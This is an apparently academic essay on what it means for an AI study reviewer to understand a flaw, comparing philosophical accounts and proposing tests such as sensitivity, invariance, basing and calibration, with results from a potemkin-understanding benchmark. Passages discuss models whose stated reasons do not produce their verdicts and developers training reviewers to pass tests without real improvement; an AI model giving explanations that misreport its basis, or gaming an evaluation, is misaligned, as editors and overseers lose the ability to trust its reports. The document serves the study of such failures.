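For the reviewer, *T* is the vitamin D study, including the 40,000 people in it, and *p* is whether the study supports its conclusion. *M* would have to represent how people came to take the pills and how else they differed. The links include the software that turns the manuscript into text and the steps that turn the model's output into a verdict. Freeborn requires these links to be in place before anyone uses the system, and to run without outside help. Otherwise an editor who already suspected confounding could read it into a vague answer, and the reviewer would be credited with the editor's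 understanding.

In Freeborn's sense, a system memorises when its internal description grows with the number of examples instead of with the complexity of the pattern behind them. One sign that it hasn't memorised is invariance, meaning that its predictions stay roughly the same when only irrelevant features change. Freeborn recognises that compression alone isn't enough for understanding, since an image classifier can compress its training data by relying on the background of each photograph. But testing for invariance requires some understanding of the subject, because the examiner must first decide which features are irrelevant.

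Understanding comes in degrees on this definition. In Freeborn's example, Tycho Brahe could predict the positions of planets by interpolating from his careful observations. Kepler could derive those positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of gravity.

Freeborn deliberately keeps the definition thin, but it is too thin for the study reviewer because it requires good predictions without requiring that they hold under an intervention. Judea Pearl's notation makes the difference between observing a value and setting it precise. P(*p* | *X* = *x*) is the probability of *p* among cases where *X* has the value *x*, while P(*p* | do(*X* = *x*)) is the probability of *p* if someone *sets* *X* to *x*.

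In the earlier example with useless pills, 2.4% of the people who chose to take them had heart attacks, compared with 3.2% of the others. If someone had made all 40,000 take the pills, 2.8% would have had heart attacks, the same as if nobody had taken them. A system could meet all four conditions for predicting who will have a heart attack without tracking whether the pills prevent them. Freeborn describes a stricter causal kind of understanding, which requires tracking probabilities under interventions like making everyone take the pills, but leaves its development to others.

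Freeborn also sets language models aside as a harder case because they raise two questions that people often conflate: whether a model understands language, and whether this gives it any understanding of the world that the language describes. For example, a reviewer might have an excellent model of how statisticians write about confounding but a poor model of who buys vitamins.

### From dependence to unfamiliar studies

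The dependence account bears on trust through an argument about new cases:

1. People delegate oversight where they can't check the answers.
2. Past success carries over to a new case only if whatever produced it still operates there.
3. A judge that tracks the fact that decides the case keeps working when the cues change.
4. So evidence that a judge tracks the deciding fact is a reason to rely on it where nobody can check.

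The opening premise is only partly true. AAAI used AI reviews because it had too many papers, but human experts could have checked any one of them. An organisation that can check a random sample of verdicts can measure the reviewer's reliability directly, at least for the common kinds of case, so it needs the argument much less. The premise is true of the pregnancy study, and of any other work that the available experts can't assess or that comes up too rarely to sample.

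The second premise is true if "whatever produced it" covers both the label reviewer's own workings and the match between labels and flaws. Both produced the reviewer's past success. When the new submissions arrive, the reviewer reads labels as before, but the match has changed. A judge can still be right in a new case after the original source of its success has gone, but only because something else has replaced it, and the judge's past record is no evidence of that. If the new case is drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, the premise holds but matters little, because the editor can rely on the score without knowing what produced it.

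Most of the argument's problems are in its third premise. No reviewer can directly observe the facts that decide a case. A reviewer has to read the methods section to learn that nobody measured smoking, and it may miss this if the paper describes its measurements in an unfamiliar way. The difference between evidence and cues is therefore less sharp here than the argument suggests. A methods section is a better guide than a label because it reflects the study's design in a wider range of papers, but authors can write a misleading one.

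The new case may also depend on a different fact. Suppose the pregnancy study counted birth defects only among babies born alive. If the drug made some affected pregnancies end early, the study would miss them, and the drug would look safer than it is. A reviewer could perfectly track the differences between the women who took the drug and those who didn't, and still approve the study. That reviewer would be like EQUATION with the skydiver. To rely on an approval, the editor needs the reviewer's model to be comprehensive, which is Dellsén's second virtue, as well as accurate.

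So the third premise should say that a judge keeps working if it can still detect the deciding fact and its model includes everything that matters in the new case. This claim is weaker, but it still favours a tracker over the label reviewer, which never detected the deciding fact.

Passing an examination supports the conclusion more when fewer cue-followers could pass it. Suppose the editor thinks a reviewer's record is equally likely to come from tracking flaws or from following a cue. A tracker would judge 90% of studies like the pregnancy study correctly, and a cue-follower 50%, so the editor should expect the reviewer to be right 70% of the time. The reviewer then passes an examination that 90% of trackers but only 20% of cue-followers would pass. The editor should now expect it to be right about 83% of the time. If 80% of cue-followers could pass, the figure would rise only to about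 71%.

The argument is therefore sound as a claim about evidence, provided the examination can separate systems that track dependencies from systems that follow cues. It doesn't guarantee anything about a particular study. A reliabilist can accept every step, because none of them relies on calling the tracking "understanding".

### A correct model that does no work

A system could represent the deciding fact without using it to reach its judgment. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. We would hesitate to say this person understands gravity. A reviewer might similarly contain an accurate representation of who took the vitamin pills and still base its verdict on the word "observational". Its critique might even mention smoking, because the part of the system that writes explanations could use the representation even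 if the part that reaches the verdict doesn't.

This objection defeats any account on which having the representation is enough, but not Freeborn's, whose fourth condition requires the system itself to use its model to reach the answer. If researchers use their own tool to find information about smoking inside the reviewer, they show that the information is there, but not that the reviewer uses it. Wilkenfeld similarly requires both a representation and a process for using it.

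This answer moves the dependence account closer to the ability account. Chen and colleagues ask whether requiring a representation to affect behaviour implicitly brings in abilities. It does, but that is not a problem for an editor. The objection to the ability account was that a large store of answers could pass its tests, and the objection to the dependence account was that a model that had no effect on behaviour could satisfy it. Neither objection applies to a reviewer that gets its verdicts from an accurate model of what depends on what. The editor also needs evidence of basing, meaning that the reason the reviewer states is the one that produced its verdict.

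### Models that are useful and false

The free-fall formula leaves out air resistance, which normally affects falling objects on Earth. Physicists understand gases through the ideal gas law, which assumes that molecules exert no long-range forces on each other, and economists learn from models of perfectly rational people. If understanding requires an accurate model, much of the best science doesn't seem to provide understanding.

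Catherine Elgin concludes that understanding doesn't require truth. In a rough definition quoted in Kelp (2017), *Towards a Knowledge-Based Account of Understanding*, she describes understanding as a grasp of a comprehensive body of information that is "grounded in fact", responds to evidence and supports inference. She compares an idealisation to a paint sample in a hardware shop, which may differ slightly from the shade it stands for but still shows the customer what jonquil yellow is like. Angela Potochnik reaches a similar conclusion. She argues that nature is so complex that scientists have to pick out a few causal patterns and misrepresent the rest, so their understanding comes from models that are partly false.

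Philosophers who think understanding requires truth reply that understanding doesn't come from the false parts. In Strevens's version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, idealisations show which factors make no difference. A physicist can set the long-range forces in a gas to zero because they are too weak to affect the behaviour that the gas law explains. The law is then false about the forces, but it correctly indicates that they don't matter here.

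Dellsén offers a compromise in which understanding depends on both accuracy and comprehensiveness, so a scientist can sometimes gain understanding by giving up a little of one for a lot of the other. Freeborn requires only that a model be adequate for its purpose. Wilkenfeld requires accuracy but is willing to drop the requirement if Elgin's side wins the argument.

Kelp thinks understanding takes more than true beliefs. On his view, complete understanding of something is complete and well-connected knowledge of it, and people understand it better the closer they come to that. He imagines a sect founder who invents data and a theory about a biological phenomenon to suit his own interests, and by coincidence ends up with the same beliefs as a careful biologist. Kelp says the biologist understands the phenomenon better, because the founder's beliefs have no connection with it. The founder would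 have believed anything he made up, so, like Becky with her chestnuts, he would need to be lucky again to get the next question right.

Strevens's reply is the most useful one for the editor, even if Elgin is right about the word "understanding". A false assumption in the reviewer's model is harmless if it concerns something that doesn't affect the verdict, but what affects the verdict can change from one study to the next. If the model divides people only into smokers and non-smokers, it is good enough for the vitamin D study, where nobody measured smoking. But the next investigators might record whether each person smokes, compare smokers only with smokers, and still find fewer heart attacks among those who took the pills. If the smokers who take vitamins smoke five cigarettes a day and the others smoke twenty, the pills may again have done nothing, and the reviewer's model cannot represent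 that difference in smoking.

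## Turning the accounts into tests for an AI critic

An editor can't tell from a critique whether the reviewer distinguishes light smokers from heavy ones. To help the editor, an account of understanding has to lead to a test that an examiner can run on the reviewer. The test should give observable results, apply to systems that aren't human, and separate a critic that grasps the flaw from one that follows a cue. It should also still work after developers train their models to pass it, because they will do that with any test their customers care about.

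Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* that we can't skip the philosophy and ask only how reliable an AI reviewer is on similar cases. They imagine a doctor who asks an AI model about a puzzling patient. A benchmark score of 95% doesn't tell her whether to trust this diagnosis, and she can't pick out similar past cases without knowing what disease the patient has.

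So she asks instead whether the model responds to the factors that would make a difference to the disease, whether its diagnosis would stay the same after an irrelevant change, and whether the diagnosis fits with what the model says about treatment. Queloz and Beckmann trace the first question to causal accounts of understanding, the second to accounts based on abilities, such as those of Hills and de Regt, and the third to accounts on which understanding is a grasp of connections. They conclude that anyone who tries to separate trustworthy outputs from untrustworthy ones will bring back the concept of understanding, whatever they call it.

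### Evidence of understanding

Chen and colleagues want people to distinguish what constitutes understanding from what is only evidence of it. Similarly, a fever is evidence of an infection but isn't the infection itself, and an ice bath can lower the fever without curing anything. They imagine four scientists arguing about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has decoded features of anxiety from the system's inner layers, another has its excellent benchmark scores, a third points to its training and its dealings with people, and the fourth has a theory of what it does or doesn't experience. The scientists could agree on every finding and still disagree about whether the system understands anxiety. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise traces many real disputes about AI understanding to different assumptions about what understanding requires.

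An examination can only provide evidence of understanding, whether understanding consists in what the reviewer represents, as on the dependence account, or in an ability, which 20 correct answers can support but not guarantee. The examiner can therefore start work before philosophers settle what understanding is. For example, Hubert and Malfatti (2023), in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, argue that novel predictions are not a reasonable condition for ideal understanding. Even if they are right, a reviewer's success on new studies could still be good evidence of understanding.

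Whether passing a test constitutes understanding or is only evidence of it matters most when developers train a reviewer to pass. If passing were all there is to understanding, that training would give the reviewer understanding. But if passing is only evidence, the training may improve the reviewer's test results without improving its understanding. Chen and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

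### The right history

Some philosophers think a system must also have the right causal history with its subject. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that puts a picture in "class 949". Knowing that the people who labelled the training pictures were looking at strawberries helps us find out what that class is about. They also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex over many sessions. Another person, Alex B., is so similar that the same number of sessions with her would have left the therapist in the same state. Many people would still say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met, and only history can explain the difference.

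The example gives the editor no test, though it is persuasive about whom the therapist understands. Suppose two reviewers are identical inside, but one learned from real studies and the other from invented ones that happened to teach it the same things. They will give the same verdict on every study, so no examination can tell them apart and the journal has no reason to prefer either. Learning from real studies doesn't rule out reliance on cues either, since the label reviewer could have learned its rule from thousands of them.

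A reviewer's training history is still useful evidence. Records could show whether the reviewer had already seen a statistician's letter about the vitamin D study. They could also show whether its training text came mostly from other models. Chen and colleagues say that repeatedly training on such text can ruin a model's performance. An examiner should ask for these records but still test the reviewer.

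### The feeling of understanding

The case for counting conscious experience as part of understanding is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, Bourget (2015) considers someone who sees no colours and correctly believes that ripe tomatoes are red. This person could learn that tomatoes are the same colour as fire engines, and which wavelengths they reflect, yet still seem not to grasp that they are red. Bourget argues that the lack of conscious colour experience explains this better than any gap in the inferences the person can draw.

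Experience can also change what people do. *Why Mary left her room* points out that we often don't act on our beliefs until we experience them in some way. A smoker may know the statistics for decades and quit only after watching a relative die of lung cancer.

A reviewer might need a feeling of this kind to judge whether a questionnaire captures what grief is like, but it is much harder to see why it would need one to notice that nobody measured smoking. The tomato example also shows why this requirement is hard to test. The example is most convincing when the colour-blind person can say and infer everything that other people can, but then their answers won't reveal what they lack.

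There is no widely accepted way to measure experience, and a language model can learn from human writing to report a flash of insight. Even in people, the feeling of understanding is a poor guide, since those who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism often find they can't explain it. The examiner can test whether the reviewer acts on its beliefs by checking what it recommends.

### Skills that deserve praise

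Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* proposes a different addition. An agent has pragmatic understanding of a system if and only if they both have the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve their goals and deserve praise for gaining those skills. Skills take deliberate practice, unlike some abilities. Anyone with normal sight can look at an X-ray, but radiologists have to learn how to find a tumour in one.

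To deserve praise, an agent must be aware of the consequences of its actions and have control over them. Stuart goes along with what he takes to be the majority view among philosophers of AI, that current and near-future systems can't bear this kind of responsibility. On that view, no AI reviewer would have pragmatic understanding, however well it performed. A laboratory that uses AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, can have some, because the people in it bear the responsibility.

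Stuart considers dropping the requirement of responsibility so that AI systems could qualify, but objects that calculators and telescopes already outperform us without deserving credit for an intellectual achievement. That objection is reasonable if the question is who deserves credit, but an editor can rely on a tool that deserves none. The useful part of Stuart's account is that a skill is better developed if it holds up when the environment changes, which an examiner can test. Responsibility still matters because somebody has to answer for a bad decision to publish, and if the reviewer can't, the editor must.

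### The accounts compared

The table compares the accounts on the four points that matter to the editor. "Training" means training aimed at passing the test.

| What the account requires | Can an examiner observe it? | Does it apply to AI systems? | Does it separate flaw from cue? | Does it survive training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True verdicts and a good track record | Yes, where people know the answers | Yes | Not while the cue matches the flaw | Poorly, once the cases are public |
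| Abilities to use an explanation | Yes | Yes, if belief isn't required | Yes, with well-chosen cases | Only if the cases are new |
| A grasp of what depends on what | Indirectly, from answers or from inside the model | Yes | Yes, if the grasp produces the verdict | Better, if both kinds of evidence agree |
| Compression of many facts into few | Partly | Yes | No, because a cue can be the shorter rule | Poorly |
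| Skills that deserve praise | The skills, but not the praise | Not to current systems, on Stuart's view | Yes, if the skills are robust | Only if the cases are new |
| The right causal history | From training records | Yes | No | Yes, but it doesn't expose cues |
| A feeling of understanding | No accepted measure exists | Unknown | No | No, because a model can learn to report it |

The ability and dependence accounts yield the best tests. An examiner can draw tasks from the ability account and use the dependence account to decide which facts to change in them.

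### Six tests

**Sensitivity** means that the verdict changes when the deciding fact changes. The examiner rewrites the vitamin D study so that a health service with too few pills drew lots for them, everyone took what they were given, and the investigators looked up the results years later. The study is still observational, because the investigators didn't assign the pills. But chance decided who got them, so smoking and exercise should be about equal in the two groups. The verdict should therefore change from "flag" to "pass", and a reviewer that flags both versions fails the test.

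In linguistics, a minimal pair is two examples that differ in one crucial respect. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a test that also contains a decoy. The verb after "The keys to the cabinet" should be "are", but a model that goes by the nearest noun, "cabinet", will prefer "is". In the rewritten study, the decoy is the word "observational".

The sensitivity test comes from the dependence account, specifically its what-if questions. The examiner changes the condition and checks whether the verdict changes, instead of asking the reviewer what it would say. A reviewer that passes may understand what drawing lots achieves, or it may have learned that "drew lots" is a good sign. It may also miss some other deciding fact, such as the pregnancies left out of a study that counts only live births.

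To test **invariance**, the examiner makes edits that shouldn't matter, such as moving the investigators to a less famous university, reordering the paragraphs or giving the pills a new brand name. Since a language model may give different verdicts on the same text, the examiner should first run the reviewer on the original several times. The reviewer fails if its verdict changes more often after the edits than between those runs. Both leading accounts support this test, because trivial changes shouldn't disrupt an ability or the kind of internal model that Freeborn requires.

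An invariance test is easy to get wrong. Changing "prevents heart attacks" to "was associated with fewer heart attacks" may look like a change of style, but it can remove the causal claim that made the study flawed. Passing the test also shows little unless the program changes its verdict when the flaw is removed, because a program that flags everything would pass too.

The test of **transfer**, which comes from Hills's ability account, needs a new kind of case. After testing the reviewer on vitamin pills, the examiner could give it a report that patients of the city's best surgeon die more often than other surgeons' patients. The reviewer should ask whether this surgeon operates on the sickest patients. It fails if it accepts the comparison, or if it just repeats the objection about unmeasured smoking that was right for the vitamin pills.

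How far the reason should transfer depends on the job. *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2025) proposes judging understanding by the number and complexity of the what-if questions someone can answer, but says the relevant questions depend on context. Even if the reviewer passes, the examiner can't be sure the case was new to the reviewer, because its training text may have mentioned surgeons' death rates as often as vitamin pills.

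The examiner tests **discrimination**, which comes from Khalifa's version of the ability account, by showing the reviewer two criticisms of the vitamin D study and asking which is right. One criticism is about smoking and exercise, and the other is about sample size. Some questions should have no right option, and some should describe evidence that doesn't settle which option is right. The reviewer fails if it does no better than chance, or if its choice depends on which criticism comes first. The same person should write both criticisms at the same length, or the reviewer may learn to pick the longer one. Even a perfect score doesn't show that the reviewer could have found the flaw unaided, since recognising an answer is often easier than thinking of it.

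For **basing**, the examiner has to check whether the stated reason produced the verdict. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) suggests a way. A person reads a model's explanation, predicts from it how the model will answer related questions, and compares the predictions with the answers. In one example, GPT-4's explanation would lead people to expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it said the opposite.

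Suppose the study reviewer says it flagged the vitamin D study only because nobody measured smoking or exercise. The examiner adds good measurements of both and an analysis that takes them into account. If the reviewer still flags the study for the same reason, it fails. If it finds a new objection each time the examiner repairs the last one, its stated reasons probably have little effect on its verdict. This test comes from the requirement that a reviewer's verdict be produced by its model of what depends on what. But a hidden cue could produce the same pattern of answers as the stated reason, and the examiner would need evidence from inside the reviewer to check for one.

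**Calibration** means that the reviewer's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The examiner asks for a probability with each verdict and groups the verdicts by confidence. About 90% of the verdicts given with 90% confidence should be right, and the reviewer fails if only 70% are. Calibration should hold for unusual studies as well as for the whole set, because overconfidence about one kind of study can cancel out underconfidence about another in the overall results.

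No account of understanding strictly requires calibration. A statistician may understand confounding perfectly and never claim to be more than 60% sure. The closest requirement is in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026), which denies understanding to a system that can't reliably tell where its patterns apply from where they fail, but even that doesn't require accurate percentages. Safe delegation does require calibration, because calibrated confidence helps the editor decide what to check.

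Suppose a well-calibrated reviewer judges 1,000 studies and gets 100 wrong. It is 60% confident in 200 of its verdicts and 97.5% confident in the other 800. The 200 doubtful verdicts then contain about 80 of the mistakes. If the editor has the time and skill to correct those, about 20 mistakes remain, compared with about 80 if the editor had checked 200 verdicts at random. However, a reviewer can be calibrated without using any information about the studies. A program that picks each verdict by coin toss and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated.

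A reviewer that passes one of these tests may fail another. Queloz and Beckmann argue that in people, the abilities to explain something, apply it and spot mistakes in it usually go together, but that in a language model they may depend on separate mechanisms. The examiner should therefore report the six results separately instead of averaging them into one score.

### Twenty studies that separate the reviewers

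In the journal's original test, judging by the label would give the wrong answer about the flaw in only one study in 20. If the examiner drew 20 of those studies at random, the label reviewer could expect to get 19 right and the flaw reviewer 18.

Now suppose the examiner builds 20 studies in which the label always wrongly predicts whether the study is flawed. Ten are observational studies with sound conclusions, like the one in which the health service drew lots. Ten are randomised trials with a fatal flaw, like the one that lost the people who felt unwell. The label reviewer flags the sound studies and passes the flawed ones, so it gets about 0 of the 20 right. The flaw reviewer gets about 18 right if its skill carries over to these studies.

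Twenty studies are enough to distinguish a reviewer that is right 90% of the time from one that guesses and is right half the time, because the gap in accuracy is so large. If the pass mark is 15 and the verdicts are independent, the first will pass about 99% of the time and the second about 2%.

Many reviewers will fall between these extremes. A reviewer that follows the label in a random 30% of cases and looks for the flaw in the rest would score 91.5% on the journal's original test, slightly better than the flaw reviewer, but would on average get only about 12.6 of the 20 new studies right.

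With the design so far, a program could get all 20 right by flagging every randomised trial and passing every observational study. The examiner can prevent this by mixing in 20 ordinary studies in which label and flaw agree. The label reviewer and this program would then each score about 20 out of 40, and the flaw reviewer about 36.

Dropouts could also become a cue if every flawed trial had them. Some sound trials should therefore mention dropouts that didn't undermine the result, and some flawed trials should have a different flaw. The examiner can balance cues this way only if someone has thought of them.

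The same 20 studies can serve several of the six tests. The examiner can mark the reviewer's reasons, reword each study to check invariance, and ask for probabilities. If the label reviewer learned from the journal's old test to report 95% confidence, it was perfectly calibrated on that test, but on the new studies it will still report 95% confidence and almost always be wrong.

### What the examiner must know

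Whoever builds these studies has to know which fact decides each one. That is easy for the vitamin D study but impossible for a study whose statistics nobody at the journal can follow. Tests on studies that experts understand can therefore support only an inference about the pregnancy study.

The examiner can narrow this gap a little by testing how the reviewer's confidence responds to changes in the text, instead of checking its verdicts. Nobody knows whether the pregnancy drug is harmful, but if a new paragraph reveals that doctors gave it mainly to women who were already seriously ill, the reviewer should become less confident that the drug caused the bad outcomes. If only the hospital's name changes, its confidence should stay the same. The examiner doesn't need to know the right verdict to run these checks, but does need to know that illness matters and the hospital's name doesn't, so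 the test will also miss any flaw that no expert has noticed.

Publishing the 20 studies online causes a different problem, because their answers can end up in the next model's training text. Millière and Buckner list such contamination among the ways models can be right for the wrong reasons. The journal can keep its studies secret and write new ones for each model, but developers may still know the method. They could generate a million studies that have the label without the flaw or the flaw without the label, and train a reviewer on those.

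That training might teach the reviewer to look for the flaw, as the editor wants, since that is one way to get a million such studies right. But if a program generated them all, the program may have left traces, perhaps by describing every harmless dropout in the same few phrases, and the reviewer could learn those phrases instead. Testing it on new studies by different authors, with flaws that the training set left out, would help to show which it had learned.

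### One account or a hybrid

If examiners need to know which facts matter before they can test an ability, the two leading accounts may be more similar than they look. For this reason, Chen and colleagues leave open whether the accounts converge in practice. Queloz and Beckmann go further and combine them, requiring both the right internal organisation and an effect on what the model does. They hold that a model understands what it is doing when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal machinery that reliably reflects the parts of the subject that matter to the task. The case at hand must activate this machinery correctly, and the machinery must control the output.

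In *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*, Barman, Caron and colleagues (2024) argue for judging understanding by abilities alone. Teachers assess students' understanding with examinations, without inspecting their brains. Barman and colleagues also think that different mechanisms can produce the same understanding, in which case demanding a particular one would be unfair to machines. Yet the first part of their test uses factual questions to measure whether the agent has "a sufficiently complete representation" of the phenomenon. Stuart doubts that behaviour can reveal whether an AI system has such a representation, or how good it is.

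Relying on representations alone also has critics. Many AI researchers look for a world model, an internal representation that simulates part of the world so the system can predict what will happen. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) use cases from the philosophy of science to question whether having a world model amounts to human-like understanding. In their earlier paper, Beckmann and Queloz proposed tiers of understanding instead of a single yes-or-no standard. Chen and colleagues are willing to use several concepts of understanding, depending on what a system is for.

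The hybrid is the better guide for delegation, mainly because an editor who uses it will look for two kinds of evidence. Suppose a reviewer has a 50% chance of being a tracker. If it passes the earlier examination, which 90% of trackers and 20% of cue-followers would pass, that chance rises to about 82%. If it then passes a check of its internal workings that 80% of trackers and 30% of cue-followers pass, the chance rises to about 92%, provided the two checks' errors are independent.

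The hybrid could be too strict as a definition. A reviewer might pass all six tests on new studies for years while researchers find only a collection of rough rules inside it. Barman and colleagues could credit it with understanding based on its answers alone. Queloz and Beckmann wouldn't rule out that it understands either, because they argue that several rough rules can correct one another and together make a sound procedure. An editor shouldn't dismiss such a reviewer for using rough rules, but should find out which rule it relies on when the studies change.

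## Behavioural evidence: explaining, applying and answering what-if questions

A reviewer that can explain confounding correctly might still miss it in a study. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found many such gaps between explaining a concept and using it. In their opening example, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it answered correctly that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. They then gave it a poem whose four lines ended in "out", "frost", a blank and "lost". The blank needed a word that rhymes with "out", such as "stout", but GPT-4o chose "soft". Yet when asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly said they don't.

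"Soft" nearly rhymes with "frost" and "lost", which end the lines just before and after the blank, so GPT-4o may have tried to rhyme with the nearest lines instead of the right one. Whatever the cause, its explanation was a poor guide to what it would write. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

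### Exams written for people

Nobody can test a student on every possible haiku, but according to Mancoridis and colleagues, a few questions are usually enough because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of orderly ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

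Formally, let *X* be the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* labels each string valid or invalid, and *f\** is the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal subset of *X* such that anyone with an interpretation in *F*ₕ who labels every string in *S* correctly must have the interpretation *f\**.

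Suppose students misunderstand confounding in only two ways. Some think a large sample removes it, and others think every observational study is confounded. An examiner could expose both mistakes by asking about two studies, the vitamin D study and the version in which a health service drew lots for the pills. For students, those two questions would form a keystone set. But a program that passes any study containing the word "lots", and flags the rest, would also get both right. No student makes this mistake, so the examiner didn't design the exam to catch it.

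A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misinterprets the concept elsewhere. Exams made for people are therefore valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. If they don't, a high score still predicts a high score on more questions from the same source, but it no longer supports conclusions about other uses of the concept, which are usually the reason for giving the exam.

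### Right definitions, wrong uses

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. Overall, the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time.

When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers checked whether it could use it. The models misclassified about 28% of examples, where guessing would have got half of them wrong. They failed 40% of the time when they had to write an example that met certain constraints, and 40% of the time when they had to edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, a case of the concept. The published rate for classification is 0.55, because the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean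 guessing. (The conference version gives an overall figure of 0.44, but its own rows average 0.55.)

These tasks come close to the transfer test, and the results fit the ability account. Hills lists explaining something in your own words and drawing the right conclusion about a new case as separate abilities, and the models were much better at explaining. The results fit less well with a simple dependence account, on which one good representation should support both abilities. The classification figure matters most for the study reviewer, because the reviewer's job is mainly to recognise flaws in other people's work.

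The researchers also tested whether the models had a consistent but mistaken idea of each concept, or no consistent idea. They had nine models write examples and non-examples of every concept, then asked each model in a separate query to classify what it had written. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average, ranging from about 1% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, which publishes items from the benchmark with the models' answers, shows one such contradiction. GPT-4o described a two-player game and correctly explained why it was not an example of iterated dominance, a method of simplifying a game by repeatedly eliminating inferior strategies. Asked later whether the same passage was an example, yes or no, GPT-4o answered incorrectly.

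A second automated procedure started from questions in a standard benchmark. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, deliberately add a mistake to some of the answers, and then grade them. About 31% of the time, the grade differed from the expected one. In one case, a Claude model correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong.

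Mancoridis and colleagues call this figure a lower bound, since a model may also approve its own wrong answers. That is fair if every disagreement reveals a misunderstanding. But a model that miscounts generations once may still understand what a cousin is, just as people who make arithmetic mistakes can understand addition.

### How much the 2025 results prove

People memorise definitions too. Alice learned from a textbook why ammonia is polar but couldn't say whether water is, and teachers meet students like her every year. If such people exist, *F*ₕ contains interpretations that lead to the right answer on the definition question and wrong answers on others, so a definition is not a keystone even for people.

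Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a longer exam in which a model had to give the right definition and correctly classify up to four examples, then checked whether it would get ten further questions right. The rate of perfect scores on those ten rose from 19% with the definition alone to 40% with all four examples, which they consider a modest gain. But a perfect score is a severe standard. Someone with an independent 91% chance of getting each question right would achieve it only about 39% of the time.

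The researchers also considered whether the tasks were too hard, and responded with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept wouldn't make. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then failed to give a possible third side for a triangle with sides of 7 and 2. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked. Such examples are persuasive about the worst failures, but they can't show how often people would fail the same tasks.

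The scoring raises more doubts. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* reports that the models misclassified, on average, about 21% of the game theory examples and about 35% of the examples of psychological biases. Three psychologists reading Reddit posts decided the right answers for the biases by majority vote, so some of the models' errors there may be reasonable disagreements. The automatic marking also had problems. One task asked models to turn a story about two people dressing for a date into a symmetric game, where the payoffs don't depend on who is who. In the answers that Stanford AIMS Lab shows, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 both proposed payoffs that look symmetric, but only GPT-4o got credit.

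The 28% and 40% figures are best read as describing older models, from 2024 and early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the same 32 concepts on 2026 models. DeepSeek-R1 may indicate what a rerun would find. It was the only one of the seven models trained to reason at length before answering, and it misclassified just 9% of the game theory examples.

### What a failure shows

Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "potemkin" because a potemkin village has nothing behind its front, whereas GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and recognise that its own choice didn't rhyme. They list several ways a model can fail despite having sound machinery for a task. The machinery may stay inactive, work from a garbled version of the case, or lose out to other parts of the model that push towards a different answer. The model may also have too little room to compute, which longer reasoning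 can fix. A wrong answer alone doesn't reveal which of these happened. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) adds that inferring from particular failures that a system lacks a capability makes sense only if the system must have that capability at the human level or not at all.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the rhyme example proves that models understand nothing, but it is less reassuring for an editor. If a reviewer understands confounding very well but doesn't base its verdict on that understanding, the journal will still publish the vitamin D study. The cause of the failure still matters for what the journal should do next, because changing the instructions can sometimes fix the problem, but only if the reviewer already has the ability it failed to use.

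*KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark published in November, separates some of these causes by using questions that need the same knowledge but increasing skill in applying it. In three Korean models, the share of wrong answers that came from misapplying knowledge rose from 37.3% at the lowest level to 76.9% at the highest, while the share that came from lacking it fell from 41.8% to 14.3%. When the researchers supplied the knowledge in the prompt, accuracy on the middle level reached at least 83.3% for seven of eight models. On the highest level, it ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. Telling the models how to apply the knowledge raised accuracy on that level for all eight, by 2.9 to 15.3 percentage points.

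Hills could cite this as evidence that having the relevant facts isn't the same as being able to use them. Sliwa, who thinks that understanding more is knowing more, could answer that a statement about how to apply a fact is one more thing to know, and it helped. The examiner can use the same method. If the study reviewer misses the flaw in the vitamin D study, the examiner can add a sentence saying that people who take supplements tend to smoke less. If the reviewer then flags the study, it probably lacked that fact or failed to recall it. If it still approves the study, the problem is how it uses the fact.

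Newer and stronger models still have uneven abilities. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge whether an answer is acceptable with how well they list the acceptable answers in advance. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged between 93% and 96% of cases correctly in the simplest algorithmic tasks. GPT-5.1 scored 26 percentage points lower on listing than on judging, while Opus 4.8 scored only 8 points lower. Opus 4.8 had a gap of 14 points on numerical tasks, and both models had large gaps on code.

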